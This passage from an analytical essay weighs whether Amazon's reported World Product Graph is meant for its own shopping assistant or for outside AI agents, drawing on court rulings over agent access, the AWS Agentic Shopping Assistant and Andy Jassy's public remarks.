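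The August ruling may even help Amazon's contract argument. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer's own agreement with Amazon applies. Amazon could close the accounts of people who use Comet, although it would lose buyers. It could also argue that Perplexity induces customers to break their agreements. A court might reject this argument if, for example, it found that customers had no clear notice of the rule.

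The ruling is too narrow to support Rijo's conclusion that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. It dealt with a temporary order and one family of laws, and the judges did not decide the whole case. They lifted a restriction on Perplexity but did not order Amazon to let every agent in, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later.

### Refusing entry and owning data

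Amazon can block an agent from its shop without owning anyone else's product data. When it blocks Meta's agent, Muse, the agent can't see Amazon's current price or delivery date, or place an order there. Muse can still read on the maker's website that the F20 filter fits the V200, and it can buy the filter from shop C.

Amazon could build the World Product Graph and let every agent use it, so its blocks on agents are weak evidence about its plan for the graph. The blocks show that Amazon wants to control who deals with its customers, so an open graph would be surprising but possible. Amazon might welcome agents that look up products in its database and send buyers to its store, while still refusing agents that log in to customers' accounts.

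If Amazon lost the right to keep agents out of its store, a product graph could become more useful, because agents would freely compare the store with others and Amazon would have to win more sales on the quality of its answers and offers. This could explain why Amazon would want the database even while it fights the agents in court, though the connection doesn't appear in any published part of the document.

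### Whether the graph is meant for agents

According to Slashdot, Amazon hopes the plan will stop both shoppers and AI agents from researching products elsewhere, for example on Google or Reddit. If that is right, Amazon wants outside agents to consult its data, which would support the strong version of the race argument.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the graph is more likely meant for Amazon's own assistant than for outside agents. The same summary lists more accurate answers and cheaper models as benefits for that assistant. The passages Reuters quotes are about customers leaving Amazon rather than outside agents visiting it. None of the reports describes a way for outside agents to query the graph or a price for doing so, and an agent would need both before it could depend on the graph.

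Amazon also has little reason to improve other companies' agents for free. If Muse could use the World Product Graph to find that the F20 filter fits the V200, it might then buy the filter from shop C, and Amazon would have paid for research that led to another shop's sale. Amazon could solve part of the problem by charging for each query or by requiring the agent to show Amazon's offer, though the agent's users might dislike that requirement.

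Amazon has a habit of selling technology it first built for itself. A week after it introduced Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, its cloud division, AWS, announced the Agentic Shopping Assistant, which helps other retailers build their own assistants. Modern Retail (2026) compares this to AWS itself, which grew out of the computing systems Amazon built for its shop. Amazon could one day rent out a product graph in the same way.

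The AWS product does not show that Amazon has entered a race to own product data. Amazon supplies the architecture, starter code and expert help, while each retailer brings its own catalogue, customer data and business rules. The fashion brand Kate Spade used it for a chatbot that recommends gifts. A retailer that sells only its own products does not need a worldwide product database for this. The chatbot asks about the occasion and the recipient, and it runs on a small model from Anthropic. Kate Spade's parent company launched it on 13 April after about two and a half months of testing.

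In its sales pitch for the service, Amazon even argues against a universal product database. It warns retailers against depending on general-purpose answer engines and says that "a specialty retailer knows its offerings better than any intermediary". With the World Product Graph, Amazon would be such an intermediary. Marketing is weak evidence of Amazon's strategy, but retailers could reasonably quote the pitch when Amazon asks for their data.

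It is unclear how much Amazon can learn from retailers that use the service. In *Amazon opens Agentic Shopping Assistant to outside retailers*, eMarketer expects Amazon to learn about shopping behaviour and preferences outside its own store, but AWS promises that retailers keep control of their customer data and product catalogues. Amazon might still learn general lessons, such as which features retailers pay for, without seeing individual customers' questions. Adding retailers' catalogues to the World Product Graph without their agreement would damage Amazon's cloud business, which depends on their trust.

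### Jassy's remarks on agents

Moore (2026), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried*, reported on 30 October that Amazon's chief executive considers outside shopping agents "still not great" and does not fear that they will make Amazon's site useless. His view does not fit well with the idea that Amazon conceived its database as an urgent defence against agents. But Jassy has good reason to reassure investors in public, and Amazon's lawyers were working hard at the time to keep agents out.

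Jassy had made a similar criticism in an earlier interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *My Interview With Andy Jassy*, Lessin reports that Jassy found many AI shopping tools disappointing so far and linked this to the product information they get. Jassy also described AI shopping as a potentially large boost to Amazon's retail business and was looking for ways to work with other companies' chatbots.

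If poor product information holds agents back, good product information is valuable to the companies that make those agents. Amazon could offer it to them as part of a deal, perhaps in return for a share of the sales or an agreement that their agents will identify themselves. Jassy's comments are consistent with such an offer, but he does not mention one.

The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers claims that Amazon buys advertisements in ChatGPT while keeping its catalogue out of it. The newsletter is openly opinionated, so its account should carry less weight than the court cases. If the claim is right, Amazon already considers ChatGPT's users worth paying to reach. The newsletter's writer argues that Amazon could end up buying back its own customers at auction prices that someone else sets. Amazon could avoid this by letting ChatGPT show its products, or by making its own assistant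 good enough that people start shopping there. The World Product Graph would help more directly with the second.

Amazon therefore most likely wants the graph for its own assistant first, and could give outside agents access later. That still puts it in competition with Google, which also uses the Shopping Graph mainly in its own services, but it is a much smaller ambition than supplying the data that every shopping agent depends on.

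### How firmly Amazon is committed

Amazon's commitment to the project is the hardest of the four premises to establish. The known evidence is a draft that Amazon dismisses as outdated, the contributors named in it, and one unnamed person's account of staff moves.

Amazon's commitment to the general aim is much better documented. Its researchers were already describing such a graph in 2021. Shop Direct, the attribute-extraction software and the merchant feeds are all now in use, and each could become part of it. Even if Amazon cancelled the World Product Graph project, it could still end up with much of what the draft describes.

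Gradual expansion would also make more economic sense than a single launch. Amazon could begin with categories where customers often ask about compatibility, such as printers, vacuum cleaners and car parts, and measure whether better links reduce returns. If customers returned 300 of every 1,000 misfit filters at a cost of $5 each, preventing those returns would save $1,500, before counting any extra sales. The links would matter less for T-shirts, and Amazon might never add them.

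Stronger evidence of commitment would be visible from outside Amazon. The company would probably have to identify a new crawler, since website owners would notice the heavy traffic and demand to know its source. It would need contract terms for brands and retailers that contribute data, and some of those terms would become public, as Shop Direct's have. Publishing an interface for outside agents, with prices and rules of use, would be the first solid sign that Amazon wanted to supply the whole market and not just Alexa for Shopping.
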